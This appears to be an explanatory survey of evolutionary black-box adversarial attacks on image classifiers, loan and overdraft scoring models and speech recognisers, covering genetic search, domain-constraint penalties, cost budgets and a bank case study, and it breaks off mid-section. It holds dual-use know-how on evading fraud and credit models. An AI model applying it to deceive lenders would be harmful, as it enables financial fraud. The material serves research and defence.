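# Evolutionary black-box attacks on credit-scoring and speech-recognition models

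## How does an evolutionary attack fool an image classifier?

An evolutionary black-box attack makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer without knowledge of the model's inner workings. The attacker takes an input that the model handles correctly, makes a few slightly altered copies, submits them and reads the model's outputs. The copies that bring the model closest to a mistake become the parents of the next batch, and this repeats until one copy succeeds or the attacker runs out of attempts. Most of the literature concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers have also used the same kind of search against models that score loan applications or transcribe speech, mostly taking their definitions from the image work.

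### Definitions

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, although it still passes for the original or, in the case of something like a form, remains valid. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give the usual formal version for images. Write a picture as a list x of d pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f_k(x) be the classifier's score for class k. If the true class is y, then x̂ is an adversarial example for x when

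arg max_k f_k(x̂) ≠ y,  ‖x̂ − x‖_p ≤ ε,  x̂ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

The attack succeeds if some class other than y gets the highest score, the change stays within a budget ε, and the result is still a picture. An *untargeted* attack can produce any wrong class, while a *targeted* attack must produce one class t that the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder when there are a thousand classes.

The subscript p specifies how the change is measured. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. L∞ is the largest difference in any single pixel. Adding 0.05 to each of 100 pixels gives an L0 distance of 100, an L2 distance of 0.5 and an L∞ distance of 0.05; adding 0.5 to one pixel gives 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The two pictures are equally far from the original by L2 but differ greatly by L0 and L∞, so a claim of robustness means little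 unless the reader knows which distance it refers to. All three distances only roughly approximate how noticeable a change is to a person.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. A *white-box* attacker has the model and can compute its gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. A *grey-box* attacker knows part of the system, such as the features it takes in and the rules it enforces. A *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. Submitting one input is one *query*, and an attack normally has a query budget because every query costs money or risks detection.

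Black-box attacks fall into two types, depending on what the model returns. A *score-based* attack uses the model's probabilities, so it can measure how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. A *decision-based* attack uses only the final answer. It usually starts with a badly distorted input that the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands.

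Researchers report the outcome in two ways. The *success rate* is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a valid adversarial example. *Robust accuracy* is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The two may not add up to 100%, because attackers usually skip inputs that the model already misclassified, while robust accuracy counts them as errors. Robust accuracy measured with one attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack or a larger budget may lower it.

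### The genetic loop

Before 2018 a black-box attacker had two main options. One was to train a *surrogate model*, attack it with gradients, and hope the result also worked on the target. The other was to estimate the gradient by querying the target before and after tiny changes to the input. This is impractical when done pixel by pixel, because each step of an attack on a 299 by 299 colour image needs 536,406 queries, two for every pixel value.

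That figure comes from *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which does not use gradients. The attack is score-based and targeted, and it uses a genetic algorithm, the most common kind of evolutionary search. An evolutionary search keeps a *population* of candidate solutions and improves it over repeated rounds, called *generations*, through selection, recombination and random change.

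Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label a handwritten 3 as an 8. The attack first makes several copies of the picture and adds a random number between −δ and δ to each pixel of each copy, where δ is the L∞ budget. GenAttack used six copies for pictures of this kind, but this example uses four. The attacker submits all four, and the classifier returns these (invented) probabilities for "8": 0.02 for copy A, 0.05 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.20 for D.

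Next comes *fitness*, the number by which the search ranks candidates. GenAttack computes it as

fitness(x) = log f_t(x) − log Σ_{c≠t} f_c(x),

the log of the target class's probability minus the log of everything else. Alzantot and colleagues found this more efficient than the target's probability alone. Since the probabilities sum to one, the formula is the log-odds of the target, and the four copies score −3.89, −2.94, −2.20 and −1.39.

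D is the fittest, so it passes into the next generation unchanged. This rule, called *elitism*, keeps the best fitness from falling between generations. The other three places go to children. To choose parents, the attack turns the fitness values into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides it by the sum of the results. A temperature setting, here 1, controls how strongly the function favors the fittest. At each draw, A has a 4.7% chance of being chosen, B 12.1%, C 25.6% and D 57.6%. Weak candidates still breed occasionally, which keeps some variety in the population.

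Suppose the draw picks D and C. In *crossover*, the child takes each pixel at random from one parent or the other, with weighted probabilities. The paper mistakenly gives D's weight as D's fitness divided by the sum of both parents' fitnesses. Fitness here is the log-odds, which cannot be positive until the attack succeeds, and when both values are negative, this ratio favors the weaker parent. D, the stronger parent, would supply only 39% of the pixels. Weighting by the selection probabilities, which the surrounding text seems to intend, gives D 69%.

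*Mutation* then gives each of the child's pixels a small chance of a further random change. For handwritten digits, the chance is 5% and the change is up to 0.3, so mutation changes about 39 of the 784 pixels. Finally, the attack *clips* every pixel to the permitted range. For example, a pixel might be 0.50 in the original and 0.72 in the child. If mutation adds 0.15, the total of 0.87 exceeds the limit of 0.80, so the attack sets the pixel to 0.80.

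The attacker makes two more children in the same way, and with D they form the second generation. The attacker submits all three and checks the fittest. If the classifier now labels it an 8, the attack stops; otherwise, the loop repeats. The population is small because each member requires a query in each generation. A larger population would explore more widely and finish in fewer generations, but it would use more queries in total. Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six after a trial on 20 images.

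### GenAttack's results and what overtook them

Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (large photographs in a thousand classes). For ImageNet, they attacked the Inception-v3 network. They compared the attack with ZOO, a 2017 attack that estimates the gradient pixel by pixel.

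| Collection | L∞ budget | GenAttack: success rate | GenAttack: median queries | ZOO: success rate | ZOO: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

The CIFAR-10 network classified 80% of images correctly before the attack. If 96.5% of those fall, its robust accuracy is at most 2.8%.

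The attack needed two additions for ImageNet. It evolved a coarse grid of noise 96 cells wide, rather than a separate change for every pixel, and stretched the grid over the picture so that neighbouring pixels changed together. It also made mutations rarer and smaller whenever the best fitness had not improved for 100 generations. Without these additions, the attack took a median of 97,493 queries, about nine times as many as with them.

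The query counts are less striking than the comparison with ZOO suggests. The medians cover only successful attacks, and the ImageNet test used 100 pictures. Two rival attacks from the same year, both with better methods of estimating gradients than ZOO's, needed medians of 13,099 and 14,737 queries on the same network. The evolutionary attack needed only 15 to 25% fewer queries than these, whereas ZOO needed hundreds of times as many. The changes were also sometimes visible. Alzantot and colleagues called theirs visually imperceptible, but Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used the same budget of 0.05 on ImageNet, report that every attack they considered leaves visible traces at that size.

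Square Attack has displaced GenAttack as a benchmark, and it does not use a population. It works on a single candidate image, changes a randomly placed square of it by the largest permitted amount, and keeps the change if the model's margin in favour of the right class shrinks. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, Andriushchenko and colleagues report no failures and a median of 2,859 queries, about a quarter of GenAttack's figure. The ratio is approximate because they did not run GenAttack themselves and the two tests used different images. Untargeted attacks need far fewer queries, with a median of 11 against ResNet-50, another common network.

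The closest competitor in the targeted test was an evolutionary attack using CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needed a median of 4,692 queries and also had no failures. CMA-ES draws each generation from a bell-shaped probability distribution, rather than splicing parents together as a genetic algorithm does. It then shifts the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates and stretches it along the directions in which they lay, so later generations favour changes that work well together. This requires a table with an entry for every pair of variables, or about 72 billion entries for an Inception-v3 picture. Attacks of this type therefore divide the picture into tiles, or keep only the diagonal of the table and lose the information about which changes work well together.

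Other attacks are designed to use very few queries. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, fitted a statistical model to the classifier's answers so far and used it to choose the next query. They claimed that this cut the number of queries by up to 80% when few were allowed. Within the first 200 queries, however, Square Attack outperformed their method by roughly 20 percentage points on each of three networks. In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues still treated Square Attack as one of the strongest attacks a defence must withstand, along with SignHunter, which searches only for the sign of the gradient.

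Square Attack's lead, however, depends on the structure of images. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with scattered pixels of independently random sign, the average number of queries for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. Squares work because image networks pass small square filters over the picture, and a square patch of one colour produces the strongest response. A loan application has no neighbouring pixels, so the ranking of attacks on images may not hold for other kinds of input.

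### One pixel

The other well-known early attack, described in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), reduces the L0 distance to its minimum by changing a single pixel, by any amount. Each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The search method is *differential evolution*, which makes a child by taking one member of the population and adding half the difference between two others. (The paper prints a sum where the standard formula has a difference.) The child replaces one designated parent only if it is fitter, so good solutions in different parts of the picture can survive together. With 400 candidates and at most 100 generations, the attack found a working pixel for 64 to 73% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network. These often-quoted figures come from a version of the collection with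 blurred and otherwise degraded pictures, and they include images that the networks had already misclassified. On the original test set, with correctly classified images only, the success rate fell to between 23 and 35%. On ImageNet it was 16%, against an older network and with 150 pictures. Differential evolution did better than random guessing at pixels on the degraded set, by 64% to 16% against one network but only 69% to 50% against another. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network may be vulnerable to one-pixel changes but withstand faint noise across the whole image, or the reverse.

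### Searching for several things at once

GenAttack and the one-pixel attack each optimize a single goal and treat the size of the change as a fixed limit. Often an attacker would rather have the smallest change that works. The attacker could combine both goals into a single fitness score, but would then have to decide in advance how large a change a given drop in probability justifies. *Multi-objective search* avoids this decision by keeping the goals separate. One candidate *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The search keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates.

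The usual algorithm is NSGA-II, the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. Take five altered pictures and two goals, both to be made as small as possible:

| Candidate | Probability of the correct class | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 |
| B | 0.45 | 3 |
| C | 0.40 | 3.5 |
| D | 0.10 | 8 |
| E | 0.55 | 4 |

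B beats E on both goals, so E drops to the second rank. None of A, B, C and D dominates another, because among them a lower probability always comes with a larger distance. These four form the first rank, or *front*.

Suppose there is room for only three survivors. NSGA-II breaks the tie by preferring candidates in thinly populated parts of the front. It automatically keeps the two ends, A and D. For each of the others, it measures the gap between the candidate's two neighbours on each goal, as a fraction of the front's range, and adds up the fractions. B's neighbours are A and C, and its sum is 0.57 + 0.36 = 0.93. C's neighbours are B and D, and its sum is 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21. C has the larger sum, so the algorithm keeps it and drops B. Rank and crowding also decide which candidates become parents, while crossover and mutation work much as before. At the end, the attacker has a range of compromises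 and can pick the least altered picture that the model gets wrong. Further goals are easy to add, and in attacks on credit models one of them is to follow the rules that every genuine application satisfies.

### Why the method carries over

The loop needs only a way to alter a candidate and a way to score it. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason for using evolution where the input is discrete or where no usable gradient exists.

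Evolutionary search can attack models that lack useful gradients, such as the random forests that lenders use to score loans. A forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and each tree is a chain of questions such as whether the applicant's income exceeds a threshold. A tiny rise in income usually changes none of the answers, so the score stays the same, while a rise large enough to cross a threshold makes the score jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A white-box attacker learns nothing by computing it, and neither does a black-box attacker who tries to estimate it with tiny steps. An evolutionary search can use the jumps because it compares scores after changes of any size. On a flat stretch, however, all candidates are equally fit, so selection can't favor any of them until a mutation is large enough to cross a threshold.

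Speech recognition software cuts a recording into short frames, converts them to spectra, passes these through a model and assembles words from the result. A commercial service may also compress the sound first. An attacker outside the system cannot compute a gradient through so many steps. The evolutionary search instead treats the whole process as one function that takes a recording and returns scores.

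Evidence from images suggests that transforming the input before classification does little to stop an evolutionary attack. Alzantot and colleagues put JPEG compression, which blocks ordinary gradients, in front of an ImageNet classifier. Their evolutionary attack, GenAttack, succeeded for 89% of pictures and ZOO for none, although GenAttack had three times its usual L∞ budget. Against a defence that reduced the number of colour levels, GenAttack succeeded for 95% at its usual budget and ZOO for 8%. A third defence rebuilt each picture from a random half of its pixels, so the same picture got a different score each time. GenAttack had to average 32 queries for every candidate, and it succeeded for 70% of CIFAR-10 images, again with the larger budget.

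The search needs some graded signal. If a service returns only its final answer, most candidates get the same answer, and the attacker must rank them by another quantity. For images, the survey by Dong and colleagues describes two evolutionary attacks that use only labels, EvoIBA and SparseEvo. Both look for candidates that the model misclassifies and use closeness to the original image as the fitness.

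Evolutionary attacks on other kinds of input are as old as those on images. In 2016 Weilin Xu, Yanjun Qi and David Evans evolved malicious PDF files until malware detectors classified them as harmless, using a sandbox to confirm that each variant still behaved maliciously. Two years later Alzantot and another group of colleagues evolved sentences, replacing words with near-synonyms until a text classifier gave a different label.

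## What changes when the input is a loan application or a recording?

An attacker who moves the evolutionary loop from images to loan applications or recordings can keep selection, crossover and elitism almost unchanged. The rest depends on the type of input: which values mutation may alter, which results count as valid, how to measure the size of a change, and which model output the search can use as fitness.

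A loan record is a row of named fields, such as the applicant's income, the amount requested and the purpose of the loan. *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) studies a bank's overdraft-approval system with 46 fields, of which an attacker could change 16. A recording is a list of air-pressure measurements called *samples*. Speech collections commonly use 16,000 samples for each second of audio (16 kHz).

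| | CIFAR-10 image | Loan or overdraft record | One-second recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the search may change | 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) | 16 of 46 in the bank's system | 16,000 at 16 kHz |
| Type of value | Whole numbers from 0 to 255, usually rescaled to 0–1 | Amounts, counts, ratios, yes/no answers and categories | Whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767 (16 bits) |
| What makes an input valid | Every pixel is within its range | Some fields keep their original values; the others obey bounds, types and relations | Every sample is within its range |
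| What "small change" means | A low L0, L2 or L∞ distance | No agreed measure: L2 distance, cost in money or plausibility | Noise that is quiet relative to the speech, or that listeners miss |
| What the model returns | A probability for each of ten classes | One probability, which the lender compares with a threshold | A probability for each word on a short list, or a transcript |

A loan application has far fewer values than a photograph or recording, but this does not make the search easy. Almost any small change to a photograph or recording gives another photograph or recording, while most random changes to a loan application give a record that no lender's system could contain. The attacker's goal is simpler, however, because a credit model has only two outputs, approve and reject, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

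### Rules that a loan record must obey

A *domain constraint* is a rule that every real input obeys. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four types for tabular data (data in rows and columns). *Immutability* specifies which fields the attacker cannot change. *Bounds* set the lowest and highest value of a field. *Type* specifies whether a field holds a continuous number, a whole number or a category. *Relations* connect fields. For instance, a debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income.

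Most studies of constrained attacks on credit models use the LCLD dataset. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, built it from the public loan records of Lending Club, an American online lender. Each record has 47 fields. They treated the 19 fields under Lending Club's control as immutable, which leaves 28 *mutable features* that the attacker can change. They set a minimum and a maximum for each field, 94 bounds in all, at the most extreme values in the training data. They also identified ten relations, three linear and seven non-linear. Because the bounds come from past loans rather than the lender's policy, a loan slightly larger than any in the training data counts as invalid even if Lending Club would have granted it.

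To make one attack work for many kinds of data, Simonetto and colleagues wrote a small language for such rules:

ω ::= ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψ_k}

ψ ::= c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | x_i

The first line defines a rule, ω. It can be two rules joined by "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), a comparison of two numerical expressions, or a list of allowed values. The sign ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. The second line defines a numerical expression, ψ. It can be a constant c, a field f, two expressions joined by an arithmetic operation ⊕ (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division), or x_i, the value that field i had before the attack.

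If x_i is a field's original value and f is its value after the attack, the rule f = x_i makes the field immutable. The rule f ≥ x_i lets the field increase but not decrease, which suits a count of past events that nobody can undo. Conditional rules can also be expressed by rewriting "if a > 0, then b > 0" as "a ≤ 0 or b > 0".

The framework turns each rule into a *penalty*, a number that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. Nearly all early candidates break some rule, so if they were only labeled valid or invalid, selection could not favor the ones closest to being valid.

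| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | The absolute value of ψ₁ − ψ₂ |
| ψ ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψ_k} | The absolute difference between ψ and the nearest allowed value |
| ω₁ and ω₂ | The sum of the two penalties |
| ω₁ or ω₂ | The smaller of the two penalties |

The record is valid only if its penalties for all the rules add up to zero. MoEvA2, the evolutionary attack in the same paper, minimises this total along with the model's probability and the distance from the original record.

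The relation between a loan and its monthly instalment shows how a penalty guides the search. In LCLD, the instalment I, the amount L, the interest rate R and the term T must satisfy

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14 dollars, with (1 + R)^T at about 1.431. If a mutation cuts the amount to 9,000 dollars but leaves the instalment unchanged, the correct instalment becomes 298.93 dollars and the penalty is the difference, about 33.2. If a later mutation moves the instalment to 310 dollars, the penalty falls to about 11.1, and the search can rank that candidate higher although it is still invalid. Without this graded penalty, the search would have to find the right instalment by chance. A mutation that picked an instalment at random between 0 and 1,500 dollars, to the cent, would succeed about once in 150,000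 attempts.

If penalties in different units were simply added, an error of 33.2 dollars in the instalment would far outweigh an error of 0.2 in a debt ratio. Ghamizi and colleagues normalise the penalties before averaging them. If instalments in the data span 1,500 dollars, dividing by that span turns 33.2 into 0.022. Rounding can also create a penalty in a valid record. The exact instalment in the example is 332.1431 dollars, so rounding it to the cent gives a penalty of about 0.003. The program needs to allow a small tolerance, because a test for exactly zero would reject the record.

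An attack can also repair the record. After every step, the 2024 attack by Simonetto and colleagues overwrites the dependent field with the value the formula requires, here 298.93 dollars. Repairing the record only at the end works less well. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues ran an ordinary gradient attack on LCLD and then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid record close to the result. The solver seldom found one, and when it did, the repair had undone the changes that fooled the model, so the model classified the record correctly.

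### How large is a small change to a loan?

Most of these studies still use the L2 distance from image research. On LCLD, the 2021 attack rescales every field to between 0 and 1 and allows an L2 distance of up to 0.2, out of a possible √47, or about 6.86. This lets one field change by a fifth of its range, or four fields by a tenth each.

This treats the fields unevenly. Changing a yes/no field from 0 to 1 is a distance of 1. Changing a category is a distance of √2, about 1.41, because the record uses a separate yes/no field for each category and two of them must flip. Both distances exceed the budget of 0.2 and the 2024 paper's budget of 0.5, so the attacker cannot change any yes/no answer or category, even though that might be the easiest change to make on the form. The budget is too loose for amounts of money. If incomes in the data run from zero to 5 million dollars, an applicant's income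 can rise by 1 million dollars without exceeding the budget of 0.2.

The distance is just as weak a guide to what a person would notice. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people spot altered records more easily than altered pictures. It shows the same gradient attack on a photograph of a sleeping koala, where the change is hard to see, and on a patient's diabetes record, where it stands out. The paper proposes seven properties of an inconspicuous change. Three are domain constraints under other names: immutability, feasible values and consistency between fields. The other four measure the distance from the original, the number of fields changed, the sensitivity of those fields and the deviation from the usual pattern of the data.

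*Sensitivity* divides the change in each numerical field by the field's standard deviation, so a change of 1,000 dollars counts for more where most applicants have similar values. *Deviation* also accounts for how fields vary together. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, √((x̂ − x) V⁻¹ (x̂ − x)ᵀ), where V is the table of variances and covariances of the fields. Suppose income and loan amount have a correlation of 0.9, so people with higher incomes usually ask for larger loans. Raising both by one standard deviation gives an L2 distance of 1.41 and a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03. Raising the loan and lowering the income by the same amounts gives the same L2 distance but a Mahalanobis distance of 4.47. A loan officer would probably also find the second record stranger.

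It is only a guess that measures of inconspicuousness agree with human judgement. A study by He and colleagues tested five attacks and found a trade-off between success and inconspicuousness by its measures, but this does not show that people would notice the changes. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy point out that nobody had checked the earlier proposed measures against human judgement or compared them with each other, and they kept L2 distance because it was the most established.

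Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy argue that changes should be hard to notice because staff may check applications by hand. However, the bank's overdraft system sends only rejected requests to an employee and approves the others automatically, so no employee would see a successful adversarial request until after the bank had paid.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, would drop imperceptibility as the main criterion. They ask whether a change from 200 to 201 dollars in a transaction is imperceptible, and whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is. The first question has no clear answer and the second hardly makes sense. A fraudster who gets a 2,000-dollar transaction past the detector instead of a 200-dollar one has made a perceptible change and gained by it. They therefore replace the distance budget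 with a cost budget. The attacker looks for a record x′ that changes the model's decision while

c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where c is the cost of turning x into x′, for instance in dollars. In their experiments the total is the sum of the costs for each changed field. Unlike a distance, the cost can differ between raising a value and lowering it. The costs refer to things an attacker would actually do: for a system that detects automated Twitter accounts, they assume that the attacker buys older accounts, likes and retweets on darknet markets.

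Their second proposal accounts for the attacker's gain. The *utility* of an attack is the gain g minus the cost, and the attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least a margin τ. Each record therefore has its own budget, because the cost cannot exceed g − τ. An attacker who wants a profit of at least 50 dollars can spend up to 150 on a fraud worth 200 and up to 1,950 on one worth 2,000.

The results depend heavily on how much each change is assumed to cost the attacker. On data about home-loan applicants, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change 28 of 33 fields, including the time of the loan appointment, and the attack's average utility was 400,000 to 600,000 dollars. On payment fraud data, where the attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device type, the average was roughly 10 to 125 dollars, depending on the model. A defender rarely knows an attacker's true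 costs but needs only a lower bound, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

Domain constraints are still needed alongside cost. Kireev and colleagues avoided fields that depend on each other and treated the others as independent, so their experiments contain nothing like the instalment rule. AURORA, a more recent tool by Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), has a similar gap because it checks validity only for categories, for example whether a field that allows one active value has two. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, they agree that image distances do not carry over to tables. Their tool adds the Euclidean (L2) distance for numerical fields to the Hamming distance for categories, which counts the entries that differ, and gives less weight to attacks that produce distant or invalid records. The limit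 on this distance is also generous. It equals two for each categorical field plus the median size of each numerical field, so an attack can change every category in a record and the result still counts as plausible.

Altering a loan application can change the correct decision, which rarely happens with images. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a new answer from the classifier must be wrong. An applicant who asks for 9,000 dollars instead of 10,000 has less to repay, so the loan may have become safer and a new approval may be correct. But an applicant who only misstates their income is as risky as before. In experiments on LCLD, both cases count as successful attacks if the decision flips, and nobody can check the true outcome because the altered loan never existed. Kireev and colleagues explicitly do not require the true class to stay the same. They treat any feasible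 change as a threat if it gets the attacker the desired decision at an affordable cost.

### From sound wave to spectral features

With recordings, the difficulties come from how a speech recogniser processes the sound and how people hear it. Recordings have no rules comparable to the instalment formula.

The *waveform* is a plot of the samples against time. Many recognisers first convert it into *Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients* (MFCCs). In *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022) call these probably the most popular features for speech. The software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. For each frame, it calculates the energy at each frequency and adds up the energies in bands that are narrow for low tones and wide for high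 ones, roughly as in human hearing. It then takes the logarithm of each band's energy, applies a cosine transform and keeps the first few results, often 13. This reduces one second of speech from 16,000 samples to 1,274 numbers (98 frames of 13). The method is designed to discard detail, because much of that detail has little to do with which word the speaker said.

These steps led to the first genetic attack on speech. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) wrote that the spectrum and MFCC stages were not differentiable, so an attacker could not trace the model's error back to the samples. They considered using gradients to find adversarial MFCCs and converting these back into sound, but chose a genetic algorithm instead.

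Their claim was too strong. Computing a spectrum involves weighted sums and squares, which have derivatives, and a logarithm has one wherever a band contains any energy, so the obstacle was practical rather than mathematical. According to Huynh and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner optimised the raw waveform directly through a complete recogniser, DeepSpeech, with a 100% success rate. An attacker who has the speech model can therefore use gradients, unlike one who has a random forest. Evolutionary search for speech is mainly of interest to attackers without access to the model.

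### Measuring the noise

Engineers compare the strength of two sounds in decibels (dB). For amplitudes, the figure is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, so a factor of ten is 20 dB and a factor of a hundred is 40 dB. Studies of audio attacks use two versions. *Decibel distortion* compares the largest change δ to any sample with the largest sample in the original x:

distortion = 20 log₁₀ (max |δ_i| / max |x_i|).

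The result is normally negative, and a more negative figure means quieter noise. The *signal-to-noise ratio* compares the total energy of the speech with that of the noise:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (Σ x_i² / Σ δ_i²).

Here a higher figure means quieter noise.

Suppose a clip has a peak amplitude of 10,000 and a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 1,500, and the attack adds or subtracts 100 at every sample. The distortion is 20 log₁₀(100/10,000), or −40 dB, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 log₁₀(1,500/100), or 23.5 dB. If the attack changes only one sample in a hundred by the same amount, the distortion is still −40 dB, but the signal-to-noise ratio rises to 43.5 dB. Distortion corresponds to L∞ for images and signal-to-noise ratio to L2, except that both audio measures are relative to the loudness of the original.

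Alzantot and colleagues limited their noise differently, by altering only the eight lowest of the 16 bits in a random subset of samples. This changes a sample by at most 255. The resulting distortion is at most −31.9 dB in a clip with a peak of 10,000, but can reach −11.9 dB in a quiet clip with a peak of 1,000, so the same limit allows much more noticeable noise in soft speech.

None of these figures accounts for *masking*, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in time and pitch. A faint hiss may be inaudible during a vowel and obvious in the pause after it, but an average over the whole clip does not capture the difference. Huynh and colleagues describe a white-box attack by Qin and colleagues that exploits masking. It first finds noise that fools the recogniser, then reshapes the noise until people cannot hear it. A genetic algorithm that changes samples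 independently is poorly suited to this because its random changes spread their energy over all frequencies, including those where the speech masks nothing.

### Ten words or a transcript

The recogniser that Alzantot and colleagues attacked sorts one-second clips into a short list of commands, such as "yes", "no", "left" and "right", and returns a probability for each. Attacking it is therefore the same search problem as attacking an image classifier.

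A recogniser that produces a transcript has no such list. Even a text of only 20 characters, each a letter or a space, has 27²⁰ possibilities, about 4 × 10²⁸. The system typically estimates probabilities for characters or words step by step, then looks for a likely sequence. If it returns those probabilities, an attacker can calculate how likely the target sentence is and use that as the fitness. If it returns only the text, many candidates give the same transcript, so the search has no graded signal to follow.

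The outcome also needs a different measure, since a transcript can be partly right. The usual one is the *word error rate*,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. Suppose the speaker says "please send the money today" and the recogniser writes "please spend money today now". It has substituted one word, deleted one and inserted one, so the word error rate is 3/5, or 60%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. An untargeted attack tries to raise this number. A targeted attack needs the attacker's own sentence to come out, so the error rate has to fall to zero when that sentence is the reference.

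### Altering the record or the real thing

An attack on a loan record usually assumes that the attacker can set its fields directly. But real applicants fill in forms, open accounts and repay debts, and the lender's software calculates the fields from these actions. A *feature-space attack* changes the calculated values, whereas a *problem-space attack* changes the real object behind them, such as an application, a program or a sound. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues formalised problem-space attacks in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). They describe the challenge as modifying a real object so that it matches an adversarial list of features.

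Correctly written domain constraints allow every record that comes from a real application, but they can also allow records that no applicant could bring about. Suppose the search finds that a lower debt ratio would win approval. The applicant might pay off an old loan, but this also reduces their savings and the number of open accounts, and the new values may push the score back down. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products *side-effect features*.

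Problem-space attacks avoid impossible records by construction, but as Simonetto and colleagues explain in the 2021 paper, someone has to write suitable transformations for each field of application, and altering and checking real objects takes more computing than changing a list of numbers. The credit studies therefore work in feature space. Their results apply better to an intruder who can edit the bank's records than to an ordinary applicant. LCLD treats 28 features as mutable because Lending Club does not control them, but a borrower could not necessarily change each of them before applying.

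With audio, what changes depends on how the sound reaches the recogniser. If a service accepts uploaded files, the list of samples is the real object, so an attacker can submit exactly what the search produced. Attacks on MFCCs are the audio equivalent of feature-space attacks, because the attacker must still find a recording that yields those coefficients. Huynh and colleagues describe an attack by Felix Kreuk and colleagues that altered the acoustic features and then reconstructed a waveform from them.

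If the recogniser listens through a microphone, the attack must still work after the clip is played aloud. The loudspeaker, echoes, background noise and microphone all alter the samples and can easily hide a change confined to the lowest bits. Alzantot and colleagues fed their clips directly to the model and left playback through the air for later work. Playback would also slow the search, because 10,000 queries with one-second clips take almost three hours even if the attacker plays each candidate only once.

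## Can the search fool a bank's own credit-scoring model?

An evolutionary search fooled a bank's overdraft model on about one in twelve of the requests it had correctly rejected. The search had access to the model's probabilities and could try hundreds of thousands of versions of each request. A bank can easily provide this access to its own model, but an outside fraudster normally wouldn't have it. Ghamizi and colleagues ran the experiment in 2020 with BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg.

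### The overdraft model

An overdraft request arises when a customer makes a payment larger than the account balance. The bank's software collects 46 fields, including the amount, the current balance and the customer's history, from about a dozen sources. The model then approves the overdraft or advises an employee to reject it, and the employee can overrule that advice.

The bank had 400,000 past requests, gathered over 30 months. For each approved request, it recorded whether the customer repaid on time. For each rejected one, it used the customer's later transactions to estimate whether the customer would have repaid on time. It used 275,000 requests to train the model and 125,000 to test it.

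The model is a random forest of 500 decision trees, each at most eight questions deep. It classified 99% of the training requests correctly but only 80% of the test requests, so it made about 25,000 mistakes on the test set even without an attack.

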